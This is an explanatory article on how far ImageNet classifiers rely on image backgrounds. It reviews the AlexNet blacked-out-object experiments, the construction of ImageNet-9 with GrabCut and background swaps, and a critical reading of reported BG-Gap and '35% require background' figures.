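# Testing how much ImageNet classifiers rely on image backgrounds

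## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, particularly the subset used in a 2012 competition. That subset has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to jetties and space shuttles, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

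The classifiers are neural networks. For each image, the network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the training images to raise the probability of the correct label. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which that answer matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share on which the label is among the five most probable classes. Random guessing would score 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5. Some tests use broader labels than ImageNet's, such as "bird". *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which tests 40 ImageNet classifiers, uses the usual method for such labels, which is to add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes belonging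 to each label and choose the label with the largest total.

The label names an object. The pixels of that object are the foreground, and all the others are the background. In ordinary training, the network receives a grid of pixels and a label, with nothing to mark which pixels belong to the object. As Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal*, any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images can improve the network's accuracy. Backgrounds supply such correlations because people tend to photograph things in particular settings, such as fish in water and dogs on sofas or lawns. In *The role of context in object recognition*, Oliva and Torralba (2007) averaged hundreds of pictures that all had a keyboard in the centre. A monitor and a table were visible in the blur around it, though nobody had selected the pictures for containing either. One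 ImageNet example is the bearskin, the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that military uniforms in the background seem to be enough to trigger the class, so the hat itself may often be redundant.

### Background information and background reliance

In the strict sense, a classifier relies on the background if its answer changes when the background changes and the object stays the same. To measure this, one can take a trained classifier, swap the background behind each object, and count the answers that change. The phrase can also mean that the background alone carries enough information to guess the label. That depends on the photographs rather than on a particular classifier, and one can measure it by training a network on backgrounds with the objects removed and seeing how well it scores.

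A classifier's accuracy on backgrounds alone doesn't always show how much the background affects its predictions when the object is present. Even if a background reveals the label, a good classifier may ignore it when the object is clearly visible. A classifier may also score near chance on backgrounds alone but still be misled by a background when the object is hard to make out.

A formula from Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, an MIT memo that preceded Torralba's journal article of the same title (2003), shows how the information in object and background ought to combine. Write O for the object's label, F for the measurements taken from the foreground and B for those from the background. Bayes' rule gives

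P(O | F, B) = [P(F | O, B) / P(F | B)] × P(O | B)

The last factor, the background information, is the probability of the label given the background alone. The ratio in brackets measures how much better the foreground fits that label than expected against that background. Torralba and Sinha complained that most object recognition methods of the time assumed that B made no difference.

Suppose that dogs outnumber cows by 99 to 1 in photographs taken on beaches. If the foreground is sharp and 1,000 times more likely for a cow than for a dog, the odds are about ten to one for the cow, despite the beach. If the animal is blurred until its shape favours the cow by only five to one, the odds are about twenty to one for the dog. An ideal classifier therefore relies somewhat on the background, and relies on it more as the view of the object gets worse. A trained network may not weigh the two kinds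 of evidence this way, and its estimate of P(O | B) comes from its training photographs, which may not represent the pictures it classifies later.

### AlexNet with the objects blacked out

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) ran the first test of reliance on the background on ImageNet, in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*. They made two new sets of images using bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators drew around the labelled objects in part of ImageNet. For the background set they painted every box black, and for the object set they cropped the image to the box. They then trained one AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on each set and another on whole images, and tested all three networks on all three kinds of image. For training on backgrounds they dropped any image in which the boxes covered more than half the frame, which left 289,031 images. For testing they kept all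 50,000, including some that were almost entirely black.

The top-1 accuracies of Zhu and colleagues were these:

| AlexNet trained on | Tested on whole images | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The 14.41% top-1 accuracy at the bottom right (29.62% top-5) drew attention. It is about 144 times the chance rate, on images where a black rectangle replaces the labelled object. As one would expect, the network did better where the object had taken up less of the frame. It picked up patterns from scenes more than from objects. One of its filters, for example, responded to a type of outdoor view common to images of jetties, viaducts and space shuttles.

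So ImageNet backgrounds carry information. The top right of the table is more useful for judging whether ordinary classifiers use it. The AlexNet trained on whole images, which is the one people would use in practice, got 3.83% on the same backgrounds. It had either not learned most of what a network can learn from backgrounds alone, or could not apply it once the object was gone.

Neither number measures background reliance, since both come from images without the object. The closest measure in the table is the fall from 58.19% to 50.73% when the ordinary AlexNet gets the object without its surroundings. But cropping also changes the object's size and position in the frame, and we can't tell from the table how much of the fall comes from losing the background. Zhu and colleagues also added the background network's scores to those of the object network, and accuracy rose only from 60.82%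 to 61.75%, so the background contributed little new information once AlexNet had the object. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) nonetheless took it as established that networks trained on ImageNet "rely implicitly but strongly on context". That claim is about what information those networks use, so results from a network trained only on backgrounds cannot support it.

Xiao and colleagues objected that large black rectangles introduce biases, such as revealing the object's size. To measure this, they took a model trained on cut-out objects against black, which had never seen a background, and tested it on images with the objects removed. It scored about 23% on a task with nine classes, where chance is 11%. They also found images in which annotators had boxed only one of two dogs, so one dog remained after the removal, and they took such images out of their own test set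 by hand. Both problems would raise the 14.41%.

Covering an object with a black shape can itself make a network predict that object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* examines a network's predictions at each position in a picture of a garden spider on its web. The network classified the web as "spider web" and the spider as "garden spider". When the researchers covered the spider, several patches of web beside the cover flipped to "garden spider". The cover caused this change, although it looked as if the network was inferring the spider from its web. When the researchers digitally painted out the spider, leaving plain web, the network correctly classified the patches as web, but they flipped to "garden spider" again when the same cover was added to this spiderless picture. The effect occurred mainly in convolutional networks, which include AlexNet.

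I would still not dismiss the old result.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 current models on background-only images with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and all of them still beat chance. BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional design, scored highest. CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, scored lower.

A model that scores low on bare backgrounds can still lose accuracy when the background changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that the loss of accuracy differed greatly between classes. Each class's loss was mostly similar across versions, which suggests that the effect comes mainly from the photographs and the classes. There were exceptions, including one class that lost about 20% in one version and 80% in another. A single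 figure for a model's background reliance is therefore an average over classes with very different losses.

### People, and when the background is worth using

Zhu and colleagues also tested people on their images. Few people know all 1,000 classes, so the researchers merged the classes into 127 and recruited volunteers familiar with the merged list. On 256 images with the objects blacked out, the volunteers got 18.36% right, while AlexNet, trained on such images, got 41.65%. When only the objects were shown, the volunteers did better, with 81.25% against AlexNet's 75.32%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that people classify mainly by the object and that networks rely more on context than people do.

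The gap on backgrounds is too large to be chance, but the comparison is uneven because AlexNet was trained on hundreds of thousands of images with the object blacked out, while the volunteers had spent their lives looking at whole scenes. The result shows that the network had learned the patterns in how ImageNet's photos were taken better than the volunteers had. It is weak evidence of how much either relies on the background when the object is visible.

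In other experiments, people relied heavily on an object's surroundings to recognise it. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that, in very low-resolution images, people recognised objects from context alone about as often as from appearance alone. The difference from the 18.36% may be partly due to the images. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, observes that ImageNet images often show a single object, usually close up, which leaves little background to use as context.

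Torralba and Sinha show that people rely on context when an object is hard to make out. In a blurred street scene, people take a dark blob for a car. When the same blob is rotated 90 degrees, they take it for a pedestrian, because cars do not stand on end. Without the blur, they correctly recognise a rotated car. People make the same kind of inference when objects are small, camouflaged or partly hidden. Oliva and Torralba report an experiment by the psychologist Stephen Palmer, in which observers identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a picture of a kitchen counter, and did worse when the object did not suit the scene, as with a bass drum. Hollingworth and Henderson attribute such findings to response bias, meaning that the scene changes which answer people are inclined to give rather than what they perceive. Oliva and Torralba leave the question open.

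A classifier should not change its answer with the background when the object is large and sharp. Xiao and colleagues note that most ImageNet images have a foreground that people can recognise, so classifiers seldom need to fall back on the background. Relying on the background does harm when an object appears in an unusual setting. Xiao and colleagues cite a test set by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, on which models trained on animals against one set of backgrounds lost much of their accuracy against another, and an artificial set of bird images, on which models did badly with land birds over water. Borji calls context a "two-edge sword" because a model trained only on keyboards beside monitors may fail on a keyboard by itself, yet ignoring context would discard information that helps both people and networks.

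### Editing photographs or taking new ones

Researchers can separate an object from its usual background in two ways. They can edit existing photographs, as Xiao and colleagues did for ImageNet-9, a set of images in nine broad classes with the foreground or background removed or replaced. Editing the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the edit, but the edit may do more than change the background. Researchers can also take new photographs. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) did this by having people pose household objects against randomly assigned backgrounds. New photographs have no editing artifacts, but they show different objects, and in ObjectNet also new rotations and camera angles, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the background.

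## How ImageNet-9 cuts objects out and puts them on other backgrounds

To change the background behind an object, a researcher first has to know which pixels belong to the object, and ImageNet does not record this. Some of its photographs have bounding boxes, but a box around a beetle also includes the leaf between its legs. Xiao and colleagues started from these boxes and used a program to find the object's outline inside each one. They released the result in 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Researchers still use the test images, and *DECAF* (You, 2026) ran 72 models on them.

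### Nine classes out of 370

ImageNet's classes are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so that a ladybug is a kind of beetle and a beetle is a kind of insect. To make the nine classes, Xiao and colleagues chose nine broader WordNet entries and grouped under each one the ImageNet classes that descend from it.

| ImageNet-9 class | ImageNet classes in it |
|---|---|
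| Dog | 116 |
| Bird | 52 |
| Vehicle | 42 |
| Reptile | 36 |
| Carnivore | 35 |
| Insect | 27 |
| Instrument | 26 |
| Primate | 20 |
| Fish | 16 |

ImageNet-9 groups 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes under broad labels, because too few photographs had bounding boxes to fill the original classes.

The "vehicle" class follows WordNet's entry for wheeled vehicles, so it excludes boats and aircraft. "Instrument" means musical instruments. WordNet counts dogs as carnivores, but "carnivore" here must mean only the others, such as cats and bears, because it groups 35 ImageNet classes and there are 116 for dogs alone.

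### Choosing the photographs

Only photographs with exactly one bounding box could enter the set, and most photographs with any boxes met this condition. For the versions that need a cut-out object, the outline program also had to run without failing. Classifiers usually receive a cropped image, so Xiao and colleagues dropped any photograph in which the crop would remove half or more of the box. For the versions that show only the background, the box could fill no more than 90% of the image, because covering a larger box would leave little background visible.

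They then checked the test images by hand, using an interface built for the purpose. They removed cut-outs that kept much of the old background or missed the object, and "background" images in which another member of the class was still visible. They did not check the training images this way, so a network trained on the edited versions presumably sees some badly cut objects.

Finally, they discarded images at random until all classes and all versions of the dataset were the same size. This left 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, or 45,405 and 4,050 in all. The nine classes are balanced, but the narrower categories within them are not. An average dog breed supplies about four of the 450 dog test images, while an average kind of fish supplies 28.

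The size of the test set limits how small a difference in accuracy it can show. For a classifier that is right about 80% of the time, sampling error on 4,050 images is roughly 1.2 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. For one class of 450 images, it is nearly four points.

Because 45,405 images are few for training a modern network, Xiao and colleagues also made IN-9L, a larger set with the same nine labels and about four times as many training images as ImageNet-9. It uses all the ImageNet photographs of the 370 classes, with or without boxes, and drops only enough to keep the nine classes equal in size. The fish class probably set the limit, because its 16 ImageNet classes have about 1,280 training photographs each, or only some 20,500 in total. Networks train on the whole photographs in IN-9L and are then tested on the edited images.

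Another set, IN-9LB, has exactly 16 ImageNet classes under each broad label. Xiao and colleagues could therefore train networks on the same photographs with anywhere from nine to 144 labels, and test whether finer labels change how much a network relies on the background.

### Finding the outline with GrabCut

A program called GrabCut finds the object's outline. Carsten Rother, Vladimir Kolmogorov and Andrew Blake designed it at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. Xiao and colleagues used the version in OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code, and gave it the ImageNet box as its starting rectangle.

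OpenCV's *Interactive Foreground Extraction using GrabCut Algorithm* describes the steps. GrabCut treats every pixel outside the rectangle as certain background and every pixel inside it as undecided. It makes a first guess at which undecided pixels are foreground, then fits one colour model to the foreground and another to the background. Each model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes colours as a few overlapping clusters. For a red beetle on a leaf, the foreground might have a red cluster and a black one, and the background several greens.

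GrabCut then builds a network of links. Every pixel has a link to a "source" node, which stands for the foreground, and another to a "sink" node, which stands for the background. The better the pixel's colour fits one of the two models, the heavier its link to that side. Links also join neighbouring pixels, and these are heavy where the colours are similar and light where they differ. The program separates source from sink by removing the set of links with the smallest total weight. In outline, it minimises

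cost = (background fit of pixels labelled foreground) + (foreground fit of pixels labelled background) + (links between neighbours with different labels)

The first two terms favour putting each pixel on the side whose colour model fits it better. The last term favours a short outline that follows sharp changes of colour. GrabCut then refits the colour models to the new division and repeats the cycle until the labels stop changing.

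The last term explains why thin parts tend to go missing. Suppose the beetle has a leg one pixel wide. Each leg pixel has a foreground fit of 3, a background fit of 2 and a link of weight 1 to the leaf on either side. Keeping the leg costs 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 per pixel, while giving it to the background costs only 3. The leg goes, although its colour looks more like beetle than leaf. (These weights are invented, and a real image has more links per pixel.)

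OpenCV's own demonstration of GrabCut makes similar mistakes on a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi, losing his hair and keeping some of the ground. A person then paints over the mistakes and runs the program again. Xiao and colleagues discarded bad test outlines instead.

They saw it as an advantage that the method needs no hand-drawn outlines, which ImageNet lacked at the time. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) took their objects from ImageNet-S, a later version of ImageNet that comes with masks.

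### Covering the object with tiles

To fill the hole left by the removed object, Xiao and colleagues took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph that lies wholly outside the object's bounding box. They repeated the strip until it covered the whole frame, then copied the part of this tiled image inside the box back into the photograph.

Suppose a photograph is 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and the box around the object leaves 120 pixels on its left, 80 on its right, 60 above it and 80 below. The largest strip outside the box is the one on the left, at 120 by 300 pixels. Copies of that strip, laid side by side, fill the box with leaf background, while everything outside the box stays the same.

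The result looks crude compared with inpainting, in which software fills a gap with plausible new content. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting models that learn from photographs because such a model may have learned the same associations they wanted to test. In their example, a model might fill the gap in a picture of a flower with an insect. The picture could then no longer show whether flowers alone lead a classifier to predict "insect". Xiao and colleagues add that more advanced inpainting methods can be slow, and inaccurate when the gap is large, as it is in many ImageNet images.

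The objection has merit for any background test that uses a learned model to erase objects. Tiling also has a drawback, since a patch of repeated stripes can still reveal the size of the box.

### The eight versions

Xiao and colleagues list eight versions of ImageNet-9, counting Original, so seven of them involve editing.

| Version | Object | Background | Outline from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | None needed |
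| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the box | Unchanged | Bounding box |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled background over the box | Unchanged | Bounding box |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's shape | Unchanged | GrabCut |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | GrabCut |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | GrabCut |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class | GrabCut |
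| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class | GrabCut |

They also tried blurring the background behind a sharp object, but did not make that one of the eight.

In the image of the red beetle on its leaf, Only-BG-B covers the beetle with a black rectangle, and Only-BG-T fills that rectangle with strips of leaf. No-FG blacks out only the beetle's shape, so a classifier could still use the silhouette. If GrabCut labeled the legs as background, they remain visible around the black shape in No-FG and are missing from Only-FG, which shows the beetle on plain black.

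The three Mixed versions put the cut-out beetle on a different photograph, taken from Only-BG-T, where tiles already cover the original object. In Mixed-Same, the beetle might sit on a flower where a bee used to be. The beetle keeps its own outline, so the tiles that hid the bee may show beside it.

In Mixed-Rand, a beetle's new background could be a riverbank from a photograph of a fish. If the draw is even across the nine classes, about one beetle in nine still gets a background from an insect photograph. Mixed-Next rules this out by giving every object a background from the next class in the list. You gives the rule as (y + 1) mod 9, where y is the class number, so the last class takes its backgrounds from the first. If the numbers follow the order in which Xiao and colleagues name the classes, insects appear on backgrounds from photographs of instruments, perhaps a stage. In both datasets,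 the correct answer for an insect is still "insect".

Mixed-Rand uses backgrounds that carry no information about the label, while Mixed-Next uses backgrounds that always suggest one particular wrong label. Both choose a new background for each image, so the beetle images as a group have many settings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* instead uses one kind of background for each kind of object, such as sea for every truck.

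Mixed-Same is a control. A pasted object can have rough edges and a rim of its old background, and either might mislead a classifier even if the new background did not. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws, so Xiao and colleagues subtract accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same and call the difference the BG-Gap. Comparing Mixed-Rand with Original would mix the effect of pasting with the effect of the background.

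Researchers can make the same comparison object by object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that share a foreground, and keeps a pair only if the object is in the same place in both. It found 4,050 foregrounds with all the versions its audit needed, as many as the test set contains.

Xiao and colleagues show one insect image in all eight versions, with the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The network predicted "insect" for the original, for the background without the insect, and for Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. It was wrong on Mixed-Next and on Only-FG, where the whole insect is shown against black. One image proves little, but it shows why the dataset needs several versions. Tested only on Mixed-Rand, this network would have seemed not to rely on the background.

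### From 1,000 answers to nine

A network trained on ImageNet-9 or IN-9L has nine outputs, one per class. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000, so it needs a rule for converting them to the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues do not state their rule in the paper. Anyone who uses their released code adopts whatever rule it contains. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations (2021)* did this when it scored ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-9 without further training.

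You uses the method already described for broad labels, adding up the softmax probabilities within each label rather than the raw scores. He does not apply a second softmax to the nine totals.

A simpler rule would take the classifier's most probable ImageNet class and look up its broad class, but this can give a different answer from adding up the probabilities within each broad class. Suppose a classifier gives a beetle photograph 30% for American chameleon, 20% for leaf beetle, 15% for ladybug and 10% for weevil, with the rest spread thinly over other classes. The simpler rule returns "reptile", while adding gives insects at least 45% and returns "insect".

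The two rules also treat the 630 ImageNet classes outside the nine differently. If a classifier shown a bee on a daisy gives 60% to "daisy" and 25% in total to the various insects, the simpler rule has no broad class to return, and the answer is presumably wrong. The adding rule ignores "daisy" and returns "insect", so a classifier that responds mainly to the flower can still be marked correct.

Adding up the class probabilities within each group also favours groups with many classes when the network is uncertain. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would give "dog" 11.6% and "fish" 1.6%, and so would always answer "dog". This could affect results on confusing composites. A network with nine outputs doesn't have this bias, so comparisons between ImageNet classifiers and networks trained on IN-9L need care.

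### What the nine classes leave out

Seven of ImageNet-9's nine classes are animals, and they account for 302 of the 370 ImageNet classes it uses, or 82%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorted all 1,000 ImageNet classes by hand into 11 groups, and only 398 of the classes were animals. Another 534 were devices (172), implements and containers (117), clothes (92), structures and furnishings (90), and food, plants and fungi (63). ImageNet-9 takes only the musical instruments from those 534 classes. A classifier's score on ImageNet-9 therefore mostly reflects its performance on animals outdoors, at home or in the water, and may not carry over to kitchenware.

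The broad labels also hide some effects of backgrounds. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) notes that a toucan and a flamingo are both labeled "bird". If a lagoon behind a toucan makes a classifier answer "flamingo", ImageNet-9 counts the answer as correct. Mixed-Same, the control condition, can also place a toucan in front of a lagoon, because it takes backgrounds from the same broad class. The control images may therefore already include backgrounds that are wrong for the species, and the BG-Gap cannot measure the resulting harm.

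The rule of one box per photograph excludes herds, flocks and other scenes in which annotators boxed several objects, but a photograph can still contain objects that nobody boxed. If an angler is holding up a fish and only the fish is boxed, the angler counts as part of the background, along with the river. If the classifier's answer changes when that background is replaced, the result does not show whether the classifier was using the river or the angler.

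## How much accuracy changes when the background is removed, swapped or chosen to mislead

### Networks trained on backgrounds alone

Xiao and colleagues first tested how much a network can learn from ImageNet-9 without seeing any objects. They trained one ResNet-50 on each of the three versions without objects, then tested all three networks on Original, the unedited photographs. Accuracy was 42.1% for the network trained with black rectangles in place of the objects (Only-BG-B), 49.1% with tiled rectangles (Only-BG-T) and 48.9% with black silhouettes (No-FG). Guessing among nine balanced classes gives 11.1%.

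The surroundings of an ImageNet object are therefore often enough to guess its broad label. But these networks had only the surroundings to learn from, so their scores, like those of the AlexNet trained on images with the objects blacked out, measure the information in the photographs, not whether an ordinary classifier uses it.

Some of that information comes from the object rather than the scenery. The covered area shows the object's size, which was enough for about 23% accuracy in the control described earlier. No-FG also keeps the object's outline, so it tests shape and background together. The network trained on silhouettes scored 70.9% on silhouette test images, while the two networks trained on rectangles scored 50.3% (tiled) and 54.3% (black) on theirs.

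Five networks trained on whole photographs from IN-9L, the larger nine-class set, scored between 41.5% and 45.7% on Only-BG-T. The network trained on such images scored 50.3%, so these five had learned most of the background patterns without any special training. Five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored only 11.9% to 20.7%. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, if a network with 1,000 classes puts most of its probability on classes outside the nine.

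### Removing the background and swapping it

The next table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Xiao and colleagues report for three ResNet-50s on the versions that show the object. They trained one on ImageNet-9's Original photographs and another on IN-9L, and used a third already trained on all of ImageNet. Dashes mark combinations missing from their tables.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Only-FG | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
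|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (45,405 photographs) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| IN-9L (about four times as many) | 96.3 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 96.2 | 82.3 | – | 76.3 | – |

For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the BG-Gap (Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand) is

82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points,

and for the one trained on IN-9L it is

89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points.

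Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap ranges from 6.0 to 14.3 points for those trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for those trained on IN-9L. If the two test sets were independent, the sampling error on such a gap would be about 1.8 points either way, but it is probably smaller because the sets share their foregrounds. The difference between the smallest and largest gaps among the ImageNet-trained networks is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

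The BG-Gap slightly understates how much accuracy drops when the background comes from another class, because about one Mixed-Rand image in nine still gets a background from its own class. For the mismatched images alone, the drop is 9/8 of the gap, or 16.1 points for the IN-9L network and 6.8 for the ImageNet one.

On Mixed-Next, where every background comes from the next class in the list, the IN-9L network's accuracy is 18.7 percentage points lower than on Mixed-Same. The expected drop for an average mismatch between object and background classes is 16.1 points, and the 2.6-point difference is not far above sampling error. Giving all the insects instrument backgrounds doesn't in itself affect a trained network, because it classifies each image separately. But Mixed-Next uses only nine of the 72 possible mismatched class pairs, and those nine may happen to be a little harder than the rest.

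On Only-FG, where the background is black, the IN-9L network gets 84.1%, which is 5.8 points below its score on Mixed-Same and 8.5 above its score on Mixed-Rand. If black is a neutral background, a suitable background adds 5.8 points and a random one takes away 8.5, which together make up the 14.3-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Black may not be neutral, though, since a network trained on photographs has hardly ever seen an object against a black background. Xiao and colleagues also tried blurred backgrounds, where accuracy was higher than on black but lower than on Mixed-Same, so a blurred background still gives some help.

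EfficientNet-b0, a small network trained on ImageNet, scored 11.9% on Only-BG-T, hardly better than guessing. But its BG-Gap was also 11.9 points (79.7 − 67.8), twice the ResNet-50's.

### Reading a difference between two accuracies

The BG-Gap is the difference between accuracy on Mixed-Same and on Mixed-Rand, so it leaves out any loss common to both. From Original to Mixed-Rand, the ResNet-50s trained on IN-9L and on ImageNet lose nearly the same accuracy, 20.7 and 19.9 points. But the IN-9L network loses 6.4 points from Original to Mixed-Same and 14.3 from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, while the ImageNet network loses 13.9 and then 6.0.

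Xiao and colleagues conclude from the smaller gap that networks trained on ImageNet depend less on backgrounds. This assumes that the background has little to do with the loss in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Same. Pasting accounts for some of that loss, but some may come from backgrounds that suit the broad class but not the species, like the lagoon behind the toucan. Such backgrounds may reduce accuracy more for a network trained on 1,000 narrow classes than for one trained on nine. The ImageNet networks' low scores on Only-BG-T support the conclusion, subject to the reservation about scoring above.

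A small gap can also go with poor accuracy. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared a vision transformer (ViT L-16), which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate, with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Both had trained on a bigger collection than the 1,000-class set before adapting to it. They set both beside published figures for an ordinary ResNet-50:

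| Network | BG-Gap | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Same | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L-16 | 6.81 | 81.68 | 88.49 | 96.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 95.6 |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 4.57 | 76.62 | 81.19 | 94.32 |

Paul and Chen conclude that ViT is more robust to backgrounds than BiT. ViT is five percentage points more accurate on Mixed-Rand, so it would be the better choice for classifying objects in unusual places. But ViT also has the larger BG-Gap, because BiT's accuracy is already low on Mixed-Same and falls less from there to Mixed-Rand. By that measure, the class of the background affects BiT less.

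The ResNet-50 here has a gap of 7.3 points, while Xiao and colleagues report 6.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Several sets of trained weights are called ResNet-50, and small differences in cropping or in converting 1,000 classes to nine can also change the result. A difference of about a point between two papers therefore means little.

### Why networks trained on ImageNet have smaller gaps

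The nine-class and 1,000-class networks differ in their labels and in their amount of training data, and Xiao and colleagues tested both differences. Narrow labels might make a network rely more on the object, since a leaf gives little help in telling a ladybug from a weevil when both sit on leaves. On IN-9LB, the network trained with all 144 narrow labels had a BG-Gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than that of the network trained with nine, and it was somewhat less accurate on Original.

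The researchers trained models on subsets of IN-9LB ranging from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose on every test set as the training data grew, but the gap stayed almost the same, so they concluded that more data does little to reduce it.

Their full results are less clear on that point. In the table above, the ResNet-50 trained on the small Original set has a gap of 20.2 points, and the one trained on IN-9L, which has roughly four times the data, has a gap of 14.3. That reduction of 5.9 points is about two fifths of what it would take to reach the ImageNet network's gap of 6.0. The networks in the subset experiment used a lower learning rate because the smallest sets needed it, and this may account for some of the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues suggest that photographs of the other 630 ImageNet classes could be what helps, but they leave the question open.

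Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool with small changes to pixels, but it seems to make them rely more on backgrounds. The network trains on images with tiny changes, computed to make it answer wrongly. (These changes are spread over all the pixels and are unrelated to adversarial backgrounds.) Xiao and colleagues found that this training did not reduce the background gap. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with two ordinary ones and found larger background gaps in the adversarially trained ones, especially where the training limited the overall size of the changes (the ℓ2 norm). The same happened on Waterbirds, the artificial set with land birds over water.

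### Whether 35% of images need their background

Average accuracy doesn't show which images a network starts or stops classifying correctly. A network that gets 10 more images right but 16 others newly wrong has the same net loss as one that only gets six newly wrong. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested three versions of each photograph, using Original for the full image, Mixed-Rand as a stand-in for the object alone, and Only-BG-T as a stand-in for the background alone. They sorted the photographs by which of the three predictions were right.

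| Category | Full image | Object (Mixed-Rand) | Background (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object both required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object together fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Same result as for the object | Same result as for the full image | Either |

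A photograph of a lizard on a rock counts as "background required" if the network classifies it correctly, misclassifies the same lizard over a lawn, and still outputs "reptile" for the rock with the lizard covered. It counts as "background fools" if the network misclassifies the lizard on the rock, classifies it correctly on the lawn, and also gives a wrong answer for the rock alone. Only about 3% of the photographs were "background fools" cases. Xiao and colleagues found that these had confusing backgrounds that could belong to another class.

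The two "required" categories together came to about 35% for the ResNet-50 trained on Original, and in their summary the claim became that standard models "require" the background for 35% of the benchmark. Simple bookkeeping gives a way to check it. Photographs that the network gets right on both Original and Mixed-Rand, or wrong on both, cancel out when one accuracy is taken from the other, which leaves

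(share that need the background) − (share that the background fools) = accuracy on Original − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

For this network, the right-hand side is 86.0 − 53.6 = 32.4 points. If 35% of images need the background, the background must fool the network on about 2.6%, which agrees with the reported 3%. The 35% therefore almost entirely restates the fall in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand.

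Mixed-Same was made to replace this comparison. Of the 32.4 points, 12.2 are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class. If a bad mask cuts off a lizard's tail, the network may misclassify the photograph on Mixed-Rand for that reason alone, and the photograph would still count as requiring its background. The second category is especially doubtful because the network also gets the background wrong when the object is covered. The three predictions are not enough to tell whether the network needed the background or the editing spoiled the photograph.

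The figure also comes from the weakest of the three networks. The same calculation limits the share for the other two, because the share of photographs on which a background can fool a network is never more than the share that network gets wrong on Original. The share that need the background must be between 20.7% and 24.4% for the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, and between 19.9% and 23.7% for the one trained on ImageNet. These shares are still large, but they are nearer a fifth than a third, and they still include the effect of pasting.

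A network that fails on a random background may still be able to recognise the object without its original background. For example, a lawn behind a lizard is evidence for "dog", and it may outweigh the lizard even if the network would have recognised the lizard on a blank page. The word "require" suggests a test in which the background is missing, and the nearest one is Only-FG, where the network trained on Original loses 22.7 points and the one trained on IN-9L loses 12.2. It would be fairer to say that a random background changes a right answer to a wrong one for somewhere between a fifth and a third of the photographs, depending on the network, and that an unknown part of this effect comes from the editing.

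### The most damaging background for each object

Mixed-Rand gives each object one background, drawn without regard to the network. Xiao and colleagues also searched the extracted backgrounds for the most misleading one for each cut-out foreground, as they explain in a blog post. A background succeeded if the network named the background's class instead of the object's. For example, a dog over a coral reef from a fish image counted if the network answered "fish", but not if it answered "bird". For a ResNet-50, at least one background succeeded for 87.5% of the foregrounds.

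They don't say how many backgrounds they searched. If they used the whole test set, they tried each foreground on all 450 backgrounds from each of the eight other classes, or 3,600 in all.

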